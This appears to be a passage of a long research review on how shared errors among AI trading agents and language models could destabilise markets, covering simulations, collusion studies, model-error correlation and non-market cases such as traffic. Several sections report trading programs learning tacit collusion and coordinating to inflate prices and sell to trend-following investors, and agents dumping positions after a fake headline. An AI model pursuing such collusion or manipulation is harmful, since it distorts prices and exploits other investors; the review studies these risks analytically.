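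One of Kohli's experiments does include something close to a shared error about the whole market. For five days, false pessimistic information lowered agents' expected returns. When it affected every provider, the index fell by 1.22% under today's market shares and by 1.28% with ten providers of equal share. When it affected only one provider, the index fell by 1.05% if 80% of agents used that provider's model, 0.67% if 40% did and 0.19% if 10% did. A shared error can therefore push down the whole market in Kohli's own model, and a greater variety of providers limits the damage when the error affects only one of them.

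Kohli chose the size of the error, so the experiment does not establish how large such an error would be in practice. It also does not separate the effect of the false estimate from the effect of the selling rules that the estimate may have triggered. The combined remedy cut the fall from 1.22% to 0.64%, but this does not show which of the two caused the fall, because the remedy would have slowed and capped the agents' trades either way.

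Real language models may well make market-wide errors. Kohli cites Chen and colleagues, who found that the models' forecasts extrapolate recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts do. After a general fall in prices, this would make agents pessimistic about most shares at once. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports correlated bias among independent trading signals from language models. If models are too optimistic about nearly every share, the errors add up to a mistake about the index.

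Kohli tested stronger extrapolation and found no clear difference in the tail loss, which was 2.00% without extrapolation and 1.79% with three times the baseline amount. This is evidence against the spiral of falling prices and falling estimates, but only for agents that bet as cautiously as Kohli's.

Shared opinions have more room to move prices in a market with only one asset, because anyone who sells must hold cash instead of buying another asset. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulates such a market to study language-model trading schemes. The asset is always worth $100, but a sale can move its price up to five times as far in a turbulent minute as in a calm one. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, while selling 220,000 in five minutes lowers it by 9.2% before it recovers. If language-model agents took such a fall as bad news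 and sold too, their shared opinion would directly deepen the fall.

The choice of model might therefore matter in such a market, whereas in Kohli's it did not affect market-wide selling. Kohli's agents follow equations that give them all the same tendency to follow trends, and the models differ only in their random opinions. Real models may also differ in how they react to a falling price, and a market that used several could benefit from that. However, a single-asset market exaggerates the effect on an index, because it turns every shared opinion into one about the whole market. Real agents will share opinions about individual assets as well as the whole market, and how much Kohli's result applies will depend on the balance between the two.

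### Assumed rules and assumed liquidity

Kohli assumed that half of the agents limit volatility and 30% limit losses, but nobody knows how many AI agents will have such rules. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that language models' advice tends to cover where to put new savings rather than how to rebalance existing holdings, even when the researchers provided full details of the person's portfolio. Language models without added selling rules might therefore produce less simultaneous selling than Kohli expects. But a wealth-management company can add a selling rule in ordinary software, and it has good reason to, because the rule protects each client from large losses.

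The other crucial assumption is how many buyers remain when prices fall. Kohli found no market share at which the agents caused a runaway crash, because under the square-root law each further sale moves the price less than the one before. This result did not hold in one test, where Kohli made other traders withdraw during turbulence so that the agents' orders had up to three times their usual impact. One of three simulated markets collapsed, with the agents' effect on prices growing without limit. None collapsed when the agents used the combined remedy.

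*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) studies this danger mathematically. It derives a threshold at which market-making collapses and shows that market makers return only after conditions improve well beyond that threshold (hysteresis). Kohli's simulation omits market makers who decide when to leave and investors who deliberately buy from agents selling under a rule. Adding such market makers could increase the tail losses, while adding such investors could reduce them.

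Kohli worked alone and without funding, and used the AI system Claude to help write the simulation software and draft the paper. A mistake in the software could affect every result. Kohli has released the code, data and raw results, so other researchers can check them.

### Learning to hold back

Agents can also distort prices together when they all know exactly what an asset is worth. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulate a small group of trading programs that learn an asset's true value before they trade. The other participants are a market maker, noise traders, and investors who buy when the price is below its usual level. The programs trade a new asset each round, and everyone learns its value when the round ends.

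The programs would earn more if they all traded less. In the earlier example of ten traders who value a $100 share at $104, each earns about $132,000 when they compete, if the estimate is right. If each bought only 200,000 shares instead of 364,000, the price would rise only to $102 and each would earn $400,000. But any one of them could then earn still more by buying extra, so such restraint normally requires an agreement.

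The programs learned restraint without communicating. They use Q-learning, a method of trial and error that keeps a score for every action in every situation. After each trade, the program updates the score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + best score available next)

The forgetting rate α determines how much weight the latest result gets. The program usually chooses the action with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random, less often as it learns.

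When there is little random trading, the programs learn to punish each other for trading too much. Each trades cautiously while the price stays within a range. If one program trades too much, the price leaves the range and all the programs trade aggressively for a time, which reduces everyone's profits and makes it unprofitable to trade too much in the first place.

In very noisy markets, the programs reach a similar outcome through a flaw in how they learn. Suppose aggressive trading has a score of 5, cautious trading has a score of 4, and α is 0.1. Ignoring the value of future rounds, one unlucky loss of 10 lowers the aggressive score to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5. Cautious trading now has the higher score, so the program switches to it. The program rarely trades aggressively again, so the low score is unlikely to be corrected. A lucky gain does not cause a lasting mistake, because the program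 keeps trading aggressively and later results correct the score.

Dou and colleagues call the results collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say there is no agreement, communication or intent. The objection to the word is fair and may matter in law, but whatever the behavior is called, prices contain less information and the market is less liquid. That is bad for other investors, though a market in which informed traders hold back is not on the verge of a crash.

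All the programs used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this similarity helps the programs collude but is not necessary for collusion. They also let programs choose how sophisticated a learning method to use, and found that the group may settle on simple methods that keep everyone's profits high. Common training could therefore matter by making agents' strategies compatible, even if it causes no shared error.

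### Exploiting traders who follow a rule

The same research group has found a more dangerous form of coordination among programs that plan ahead. In Dou's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), the market also includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. When these investors are numerous or active enough, the programs learn to buy together after good news, which pushes the price above the asset's true value and attracts the positive-feedback investors. The programs then sell to them, and the price falls back. The programs can also do the reverse, starting by pushing the price down.

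This coordination is harder to sustain than simple restraint. Once a large bubble has formed, each program would do better to sell before the others. If no bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a program that failed to do its part. The planning programs still learned to coordinate without communicating. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, says that the earlier programs, which only react to past results, did not.

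The idea that informed traders can profit by encouraging trend-followers is older than AI. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed that rational speculators can amplify the price swings that trend-followers cause, and *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* derives a similar result for agents that learn. In both cases the speculators profit because the other traders react predictably to prices.

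Kohli's agents would be equally predictable. If a million clients' agents must sell when losses reach 15%, a trader who knows this can sell first, help push the price down until the agents have to sell, and then buy the shares back at a lower price. Kohli mentions that other traders could act ahead of the agents but does not simulate it. Giving agents different limits would spread out their sales and also make them harder to predict.

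Goldstein argues that experiments on AI programs are more reliable guides to real markets than experiments on people, because awareness of being in an experiment does not affect a program's behavior. The simulated market must still resemble a real one, however. The programs in these studies learn over many repetitions in a market with fixed rules and only a few competitors. Dou and colleagues describe their collusion study as a qualitative proof of concept. It shows that accurate estimates do not guarantee accurate prices, but it does not measure how often trading programs in real markets would learn collusive strategies.

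## Is common training the same as common data?

A thousand agents can make the same mistake because they read the same misleading prices or because they run on the same misleading model. The variance formula treats the two cases alike. To compare them, write an agent's estimate of the drift as

estimate = truth + data error + training error + private error

The data error comes from evidence that every agent sees, and would affect even a perfect statistician. The training error comes from how the model learned to interpret evidence. The private error belongs to one agent and averages out across agents.

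Suppose the true drift of a share index is 5% a year. A run of lucky returns has added 1 percentage point to every agent's estimate, and the model they all use overestimates the drift by another 2. Private errors almost cancel across a thousand agents, so the average estimate is very close to 8%.

The estimates alone don't show how much of the excess comes from the data and how much from the training. *Machine Spirits* (2026) splits the forecasting errors of language-model traders into a common error (the distance between the average forecast and the true value) and the spread of forecasts around that average. Even models that did not produce price bubbles had some common error. But all the traders in each of these markets ran on one model and watched the same market, so the common error could have come from either the shared model or the shared market data.

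### How long each error lasts

The data error shrinks as prices accumulate. If the agents' uncertainty about the drift has a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the earlier worked example, another 16 years of prices will on average halve the 1-point error.

Whether the training error shrinks over time depends on where it enters the calculation. If the model's optimism affects only the agent's starting belief, and the agent then updates that belief from prices using Bayes' theorem, the 2-point error also halves in 16 years. But a language-model agent may reread the evidence each time it forms a view instead of keeping a running estimate, and the same weights can then add the same 2 points again. In that case, observing more prices does not reduce the error.

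Instructions may not help much either. When Chen and colleagues told language models to forecast rationally, the models still extrapolated recent returns almost as strongly. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, corrected this bias by changing the model itself. They showed the open-weight model Qwen3-32B twelve months of returns for a large American company, without its name or any dates. Each extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised the model's forecast for the next month by 0.39 points. They then trained the model further on actual returns from 2001 to 2011. In tests on 2016–2024 data, each extra point lowered the retrained model's forecast by 0.12 points. The procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

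The corrected model predicts reversals because it learned them from one decade of returns. If many firms applied the same correction, their agents would make the same prediction, and the same error if the pattern has since changed. In this sense, common training is partly old common data that new prices do not update.

A trained bias can still disappear sooner than a data error. Companies replace their models far more often than every 16 years, and a new model may not have the old one's bias, though it may have a different one.

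### What agents can know about their errors

A filter calculates its own uncertainty, which allows a cautious trader to hold less. Suppose an investor chooses a holding and keeps it for H years. An error in the drift repeats every year, while ordinary shocks partly cancel, so the position rule becomes

weight = m/(γ(σ² + vH))

where the other symbols mean the same as before. The investor in the worked example ignored this uncertainty and put 50% of their wealth in shares. Allowing for a standard deviation of 5 points over ten years reduces this to 31%.

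Adding the trained bias raises the estimate to 8% and the holding to 41%. The estimate is now less accurate, but the agent's uncertainty, v, does not change because it depends only on volatility and the length of the price history.

Finding the bias by comparing the model's forecasts with later returns would take a trader as long as estimating the drift itself. At an annual volatility of 20%, a bias of 2 percentage points a year would take 400 years to reach two standard errors.

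An experiment can reveal a trained bias much faster than market returns can, because a trader can question a model thousands of times in an afternoon but can't rerun the last 25 years to see whether the returns were lucky. Gao and colleagues also gave their model artificial series of numbers for which they could calculate the best possible forecast, and the model overreacted in all six types of series they tried. A well-designed test can reveal both the size and direction of a trained bias, whereas a filter gives only the likely size of a data error. Such tests work best for biases in how a model responds to numbers. They are less useful for finding misplaced optimism about a real company, because nobody knows the right forecast.

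A filter's estimate of its own uncertainty can also be wrong. If a filter assumes that drift is constant, the uncertainty it calculates keeps falling, even if the drift changes over time and the true uncertainty has stopped falling. Agents that share this false assumption would all be overconfident, even if each applied Bayes' theorem correctly.

### When each error causes trades

The 2-point bias greatly changes how much the agents own but hardly changes how they respond to news. Under the simple position rule, the unbiased agent holds $50 of its $100 in shares and sells $2.45 of them after a sudden 10% fall, as in the earlier worked example. The biased agent holds $66.67 and sells $2.64.

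Training can also distort how an agent responds to surprises. Suppose a third agent starts with the correct estimate given past prices, 6%, but reacts to each surprise twice as strongly as the filter would. After the same fall, it lowers its estimate by 1.25 points and sells $7.40.

| | No training error | Constant bias of +2 points | Reaction twice too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held before the fall | $50.00 | $66.67 | $50.00 |
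| Shares sold after a 10% fall | $2.45 | $2.64 | $7.40 |
| Shares sold if the provider corrects the model before the fall | None | $16.67 | None |

Under the earlier assumptions about price impact, doubling the reaction raises the loop gain from 0.27 to 0.79. A 1% fall would then grow to 4.8%, compared with 1.4% for agents that filter correctly. Gao and colleagues measured a much stronger reaction than this: a 10% fall lowers the forecast for the next month by about 4 points, while the filter in the example would lower it by only 0.05 points. They tested one model on individual shares, and a sensible firm would scale down such forecasts before trading on them. But the result shows that common training can cause simultaneous trades as well as similar holdings, by changing how agents respond to common data.

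Some real models seem to have a bias that barely responds to prices. *Unanimously Bullish* reports daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large shares, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three made a call other than Hold on the same share, they all said Buy 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time when the market had fallen over the previous month. Agents that followed these calls would own much the same shares, but a fall would give them little reason to sell together. Because the figures exclude days when any model said Hold, however, they could miss a shift from Buy to Hold after a fall.

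Crowded holdings can still make a later crash worse. A client with 50% of their wealth in shares reaches a 15% loss limit when the market has fallen by 30%. With 66.7% in shares, the client reaches that limit after a fall of 22.5%. The trained bias means that a smaller market fall forces every client to sell, though the bias does not cause the sale itself.

A constant bias also leads all the agents to sell at once when the provider removes it. In the example, each agent sells shares worth 16.7% of its wealth. Under the same assumptions as for the loop gain, the agents together sell 3.3% of the market and the price falls by about 17%, even before they treat that fall as bad news. The assumed price impact is severe, and a sale spread over several weeks would lower the price less. But an update that makes every agent more accurate could still move the market more than the bias did.

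Updates of this kind are routine. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) says that providers modify and retire language models, and that the same prompt can produce materially different answers from different versions. It suggests keeping one version for a whole review period and retesting the agents regularly. If firms then switched versions on different dates, their trades would be spread out. But when a provider retires a model, every firm still using it has to switch by the same deadline.

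Aldridge and Krawciw (*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, 2026) point out that a firm might not notice such a change, since each part of its trading system would still work normally. They recommend that firms record the model version behind every decision. These records would help a firm trace a sudden change in its trading to the provider, but only after the agents had begun to trade differently.

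### What a mix of models removes

Ross and colleagues split the non-corrective part of an agent's trades, the part that does not respond to mispricing, into three:

residual = family part + environment part + private part

All agents from one model family share the family part. Every agent in the market shares the environment part, whatever its model. If the variances of the three parts are A, E and P, the correlation between two agents is

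(A + E)/(A + E + P) if they belong to the same family

E/(A + E + P) if they belong to different families

With the earlier shares of 30%, 20% and 50%, two agents from the same family have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.2. With K equally popular families, the variance that remains however many agents there are is A/K + E, which gives the earlier figure of 23% for ten families.

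The formula divides errors into a family part and an environment part by whether mixing families removes them, so the two parts do not correspond to common training and common data. If every company trains its models on the same financial journalism, all the models may learn the same optimism. That error comes from training, but the formula counts it in the environment part because every agent has it.

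The split also assumes that the family parts of different families are independent. Ross and colleagues' own tests give some reason to doubt this. When they compared seven models across 64 trading scenarios, two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. Models from one company need not belong to one family, and seven models are few, so the test does not refute the assumption. But if the family parts have a correlation of r, the variance that remains is

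A × (r + (1 − r)/K) + E

With r = 0.5, ten families would reduce it from 50% to 36.5% instead of 23%, so mixing models would help only half as much.

Adding the parts together also hides how they interact. A model's tendency to treat headlines as true matters only when a headline arrives, and the headline moves the market only if models act on it. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, three models from different companies each sold a whole position after reading the same fake headline, and simulated markets that mixed the three still crashed. A mix of models gives little protection against a false report that all of them treat as true. Giving agents different sources could help even if they all ran on one model.

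### Similar representations and similar forecasts

Two models may agree today by coincidence or because they process information in the same way. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, try to distinguish these cases. They divide a forecasting model into a representation, which turns market data into a set of features, and a readout, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. In symbols, agent i's forecast in market state S is

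fᵢ(S) = θᵢ · hᵢ(S)

where h is the list of features and θ the list of weights.

Suppose two agents forecast returns from the same two features, the tone of the news and the recent price trend. One weights them 0.8 and 0.2, and the other 0.2 and 0.8. On a quiet day, the news scores +5 and the trend −5, so one agent forecasts a return of +3% and the other −3%. In a panic, both features score −10, and both agents forecast −10%, despite their disagreement on the quiet day. An agent that also compared prices with company assets might have found that shares were cheap.

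Qiu and Han link the two kinds of similarity with an inequality:

difference in forecasts ≤ C₁ × difference in weights + C₂ × difference in representations

C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on how large the features and weights can be. If two agents have identical representations, they can disagree only if their weights differ. Agents with similar representations and similar weights must therefore make similar forecasts. But agents with very different representations can also make the same forecast.

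The inequality sets only an upper limit on disagreement, and in any particular market state that limit grows with the size of the features, so it does not show that agreement increases in a crisis. If the news had scored −10 and the trend +10, the same two agents would have forecast −6% and +6%, which is further apart than on the quiet day. Whether shared representations produce agreement under stress depends on whether the features all turn bad together. That is plausible in a general panic but does not follow from the mathematics.

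Qiu and Han designed an experiment to test this with two groups of simulated agents. Forecasts would differ by about the same amount on average within each group, but only one group would have similar representations. Both groups would trade through a calm period and then a series of large shocks. If the group with similar representations became more synchronised under stress, comparing the agents' everyday forecasts would not have revealed the danger. A further control would give agents identical data but very different representations, to isolate the effect of common data.

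Their 2026 draft describes these experiments and predicts what they will show, but it contains no results. Its advice that regulators monitor how similarly AI systems represent markets therefore rests on a hypothesis. Regulators would also need access to the internals of proprietary models to follow this advice, whereas anyone who can query two models can compare their forecasts.

### Joint losses under stress

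Aldridge and Krawciw report what looks like direct evidence on common training. They write that when firms train agents on overlapping data, the correlation between the agents' positions stays roughly stable, but the agents' risk of losing money together rises from 39.2% in calm markets to 79.3% under stress.

The simulation behind these figures trains no agents and contains no positions. It has two agents whose returns follow

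return = μ + β × common factor + √(1 − β²) × private shock

and it counts a joint loss when both returns are negative. Aldridge and Krawciw chose μ and β so that the model would produce 39.2% and 79.3%. They present it as an illustration of how crowding could work, and its results cannot serve as evidence that crowding does work that way.

| | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one agent loses | 60% | 85% |
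| Chance that both lose, if independent | 36% | 72% |
| Chance that both lose, in the model | 39.2% | 79.3% |
| Correlation between the agents' returns | 0.21 | 0.81 |

Most of the increase comes from the assumption that each agent is more likely to lose under stress. If the correlation had stayed at 0.21, the chance of a joint loss would still have risen to about 73.5%. The higher correlation accounts for only about 6 of the 40 percentage points.

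Joint losses can still become more likely while positions stay the same. Suppose two agents keep their holdings fixed and the common factor becomes four times as volatile. The correlation between their returns then rises from 0.21 to 0.81, as in the table. Crowded holdings from a constant bias would behave this way in a crisis, and a supervisor who tracked only whether agents' positions were becoming more alike would see no change. But the correlation would also rise for two human investors with similar portfolios, so the rise would not show that common training was responsible.

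### When the same loop can arise outside markets

AI agents increasingly make decisions about jobs, roads and medical bills, and they may share errors there too. For shared errors to cause a spiral like that of falling prices and falling estimates, agents must also respond to a common quantity, change it through their actions, and then respond to the change. Markets meet these conditions, but many other settings do not.

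Hiring is the best-studied case without such a loop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is good. A human evaluator ranks the good candidate first in four cases out of six, second in one and last in one. An algorithm ranks this candidate first 76% of the time, second 12% and last 12%. If both firms use the algorithm, they miss the good candidate whenever it ranks them last, which is 12% of the time. If the firms use independent human evaluators, the firm that chooses first misses the good candidate a third of the time, and when it does, the other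 firm misses them a quarter of the time. Both firms therefore miss the good candidate in one case out of twelve, or 8.3%.

Each firm still prefers the algorithm, because it has a 44% chance of hiring the good candidate when both firms use it and would have about a 42% chance if it alone switched to a human evaluator. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, a more accurate shared tool can make the firms' decisions worse overall, even without an unexpected shock.

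But the harm does not compound, because the candidates' abilities are fixed and hiring one person does not lower the algorithm's rating of the others. In later work on hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the losses in a related model and concludes that they do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that using one algorithm everywhere does not leave more people unemployed, because the number of jobs is the same. They accept that it wastes information that several algorithms could provide and tends to favour familiar kinds of candidates over those about whom less is known. If firms retrained the algorithm on the people they had hired, this preference could reinforce itself, though over years.

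Firms can also end up competing for the same hires when they all interview the same people. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that firms can do much better if they account for this competition instead of following the algorithm's ranking. Similarly, the result for the ten traders who shared an estimate depended on whether each accounted for the others.

Traffic does have a loop, and Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured one in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. They had 50 agents choose repeatedly between two identical roads. If n of the N drivers choose a road, the journey takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so each journey takes 60 minutes when the drivers split evenly. All the agents ran on the same small GPT model, and each saw its own recent journey times.

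When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average journey took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers might switch to that road. About 96% of the agents chose the same crowded road, and the average journey took 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any one of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Very few did, and the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds. Most of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road.

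This training error did not shrink with experience, even though the agents received evidence against it every day. Human groups that received the same warning stayed close to an even split, with average journeys of 62 minutes. Some people consistently followed the tip and others avoided it, whereas almost all the agents avoided it. The common message therefore caused crowding only when the population interpreted it in the same way.

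When the researchers replaced the warning with the previous day's journey times, between 86% and 98% of the agents changed roads in a single round, the traffic equivalent of a simultaneous sale. This moved the traffic jam to the other road, and journey times improved only later. Journeys were shorter when agents received different information. In groups of 20, the average journey took 95 minutes when every agent received the warning, 71 when they all received journey times, and 65 when 5 received the warning and 15 received journey times. Agents with identical training can therefore spread out if their data differ.

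The size of the effect varied between models. The warning also pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash away from the emptier road, but it added only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively, to the average journey. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default settings, crowded onto one road even without the warning. Every prompt included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the agents to outguess each other. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that mixed different models, so the experiment cannot show whether mixing them would have restored the balance.

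A loop also does little harm when the resource the agents compete for is abundant. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes seven very small language models that competed for a resource with limited capacity and almost never overloaded it when capacity was abundant. Market depth similarly reduces the harm a loop does in trading.

Ross and colleagues suggest medical billing as another possible case. Hospitals use AI agents to write up treatments to bring in as much money as possible, while insurers use agents to find reasons to pay less. The shared quantity is the general level of claims relative to the care patients receive. If hospitals' models all learn to exploit the same ambiguity in the billing rules, claims rise. Insurers then train their models on the inflated claims and refuse more of them, and the hospitals' models adapt. Ross and colleagues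 offer no data on whether this happens. Because the loop depends on retraining the models, it would probably take months rather than the minutes it takes in a market.

Billing also differs from a falling market because hospitals and insurers push payments in opposite directions. If hospitals inflated their claims by 10% and insurers learned to cut every claim by 10%, total payments would be about right. But an honest hospital would be paid 10% too little, which would give it a reason to inflate its claims too.

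## How similar are AI models' errors?

A mix of models protects a market only if the models make different mistakes. Researchers have compared the errors of hundreds of models, but mostly on quiz questions. Very few have compared the models' trading decisions.

### Seven models, 64 scenarios

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios differed in the recent price trend, the volatility, analysts' views, and the gap between the price and the asset's true value. Each model answered each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the five orders.

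The researchers fitted a straight line relating each model's orders to the mispricing, which separated the model's usual response to mispricing from the rest of each order, the residual. Suppose a model usually buys 1.2 shares for each dollar of underpricing. If it buys 15 shares when the price is $10 too low, the line accounts for 12 of them and the residual is 3. The researchers then correlated the residuals of every pair of models, which gave 21 correlations.

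The correlation was higher for pairs of models with higher scores on general benchmarks. A pair's average score and whether both models came from the same company together explained 48% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the benchmark, but sharing a company made no significant difference. The variance that remains in the average of a very large group, the floor discussed earlier, was 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48.

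Each model belongs to six of the 21 pairs, so one erratic model lowers six correlations. A regression that treats the pairs as 21 independent observations therefore overstates how certain the result is. The models also ranged from a very small Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6. A weak model that misreads scenarios at random won't correlate with any other model, so the correlation could rise with capability partly because better models are more consistent.

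There is even less evidence about companies. The paper lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. A test with three such pairs could easily miss a large effect.

The residuals also include more than errors. If all seven models buy a little more when analysts are optimistic, their residuals will be correlated even if this is a sensible response. Averaging five answers also removes much of the random variation between runs, but an agent that trades on a single run would still be affected by it. If that variation made up half the variance of a single order's residual, a correlation of 0.48 between averages would be only 0.29 between single orders. Even then, any number of agents would be equivalent to at most about 3.5 independent ones.

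### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used much larger sets of answers from two public leaderboards. One had 349 models answering about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and the other had 71 models answering about 14,000. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

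On the first leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often than others, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for company. On the second leaderboard, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13 points more often than two average models. Models from different companies could still give the same wrong answers. A model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

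Random picking is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and a model that gets it wrong chooses the most plausible one 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. Two such models whose choices are otherwise independent would give the same wrong answer on 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or 53.5%, of the questions they both get wrong. That is most of the way from the 33% expected under random picking to 60%.

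Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the level that two unconnected models with the same accuracy would reach, so a similarity of zero means that two models agree no more than that. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks they used, the more accurate models were more similar.

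Results for newer models are less uniform. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gave 12 models commonsense questions with a hidden catch. The five most similar pairs all came from the weaker, open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open-weight models judging whether statements were true. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The errors had a correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, so most of the correlation remained even across families.

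How similar the errors are also depends on the format of the question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that all of them got some open-ended mathematics and coding problems wrong, which almost never happened on multiple-choice tests. One set of science questions switched from one pattern to the other when only the answer format changed. A model has a fair chance of guessing the right answer on a multiple-choice test, but a trader estimating a return has no list of options to guess from.

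### Hard questions

Models can make the same errors just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Suppose also that their errors are independent among questions of the same difficulty. Each model is wrong on 30% of all questions, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 9% of questions. Instead, both are wrong on 15.25%, nearly all of them hard, and the correlation between their errors is 0.30.

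Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, used the same kinds of leaderboard data as Kim and colleagues to test how much of the similarity in earlier studies could come from question difficulty. Their statistical model calculates the probability of a correct answer from the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. They subtracted this probability from the actual result (one for right, zero for wrong) and correlated these differences across language models. The correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

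But nobody knows the true difficulty of a question, so the researchers inferred it from how many models got it wrong. Suppose every OpenAI model has learned the same false fact. If only OpenAI models take the test, the question looks hard, and adjusting for difficulty removes the shared error from the measured correlation. If other companies' models also take the test and answer correctly, the error is clearly specific to OpenAI's models. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models' errors seemed unrelated, but the correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models.

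Jo and colleagues conclude that the data from one leaderboard are not enough to determine whether its models share errors beyond the effect of difficulty. On the other leaderboard, which has a wider variety of models, the models formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to their developers than to the subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real shared error.

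*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much adjusting for question difficulty matters. Across about 28,000 questions, the median similarity between models was 0.50 on Goel and colleagues' measure, and the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.02. These are different measures, so the difference between them is not the exact effect of the adjustment. In a new test of ten models, a small positive association of 0.07 remained after the adjustment.

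Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty did not explain why similarity rises with capability. Difficulty could still explain much of the similarity at every level of capability.

For a market, the direction of the models' errors matters more than whether they occur together. If a share is hard to value, ten models might all miss its value by $10, five too high and five too low. All ten would get a quiz question about the value wrong, but their trades would cancel out. If all ten are $10 too high, their trades will push the price up, whether the cause is misleading accounts or similar training. Adjusting for difficulty still helps in choosing a remedy, because using a different model would help only if the training was at fault.

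Some quiz errors do have a common direction. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models were wrong on 5% of the items. About half of their wrong answers on those items were "contradiction", which was the right label for only 16.5% of all items.

### Numerical estimates

Estimating quantities is closer to what a trader does, because the errors have a size and direction and can cancel out. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. It collected 2.5 million answers and measured each error in powers of ten.

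Averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Across questions, the correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. By the formula for the effective number of agents, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and one answer from each of 30 models would be equivalent to about 1.7.

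All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching at around two million. This shared pattern explained only part of the similarity, because removing it still left a correlation of 0.60–0.69 between two models' average errors on each question. Models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than other models.

Discussion between agents did not help much either. After three rounds in which they saw each other's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error was almost unchanged. A trading firm that has several agents debate a valuation could therefore mistake their agreement for accuracy.

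Fortuna and Bertalanič do not claim to know why the models make similar errors. Similar training text, misleading questions and mistakes in the answer key could each be the cause, although removing the questions with doubtful answers made little difference. Most of the models were also small, with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The study shows that different models can share large errors in numerical estimates, but a correlation of 0.59 on general facts may not hold for stock returns.

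### Whether internal representations are converging

Ross and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why better models might behave more alike. One is that training on human preferences pushes models towards the same kinds of response. The other is that neural networks are converging on the same internal picture of the world, as Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024).

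A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and the distance between two lists shows how differently the network treats the two inputs. Huh and colleagues report that as language models and image models get larger, they become more similar in which inputs they place close together. They suggest that all these networks are approaching one statistical model of reality because they learn from data that reality generates.

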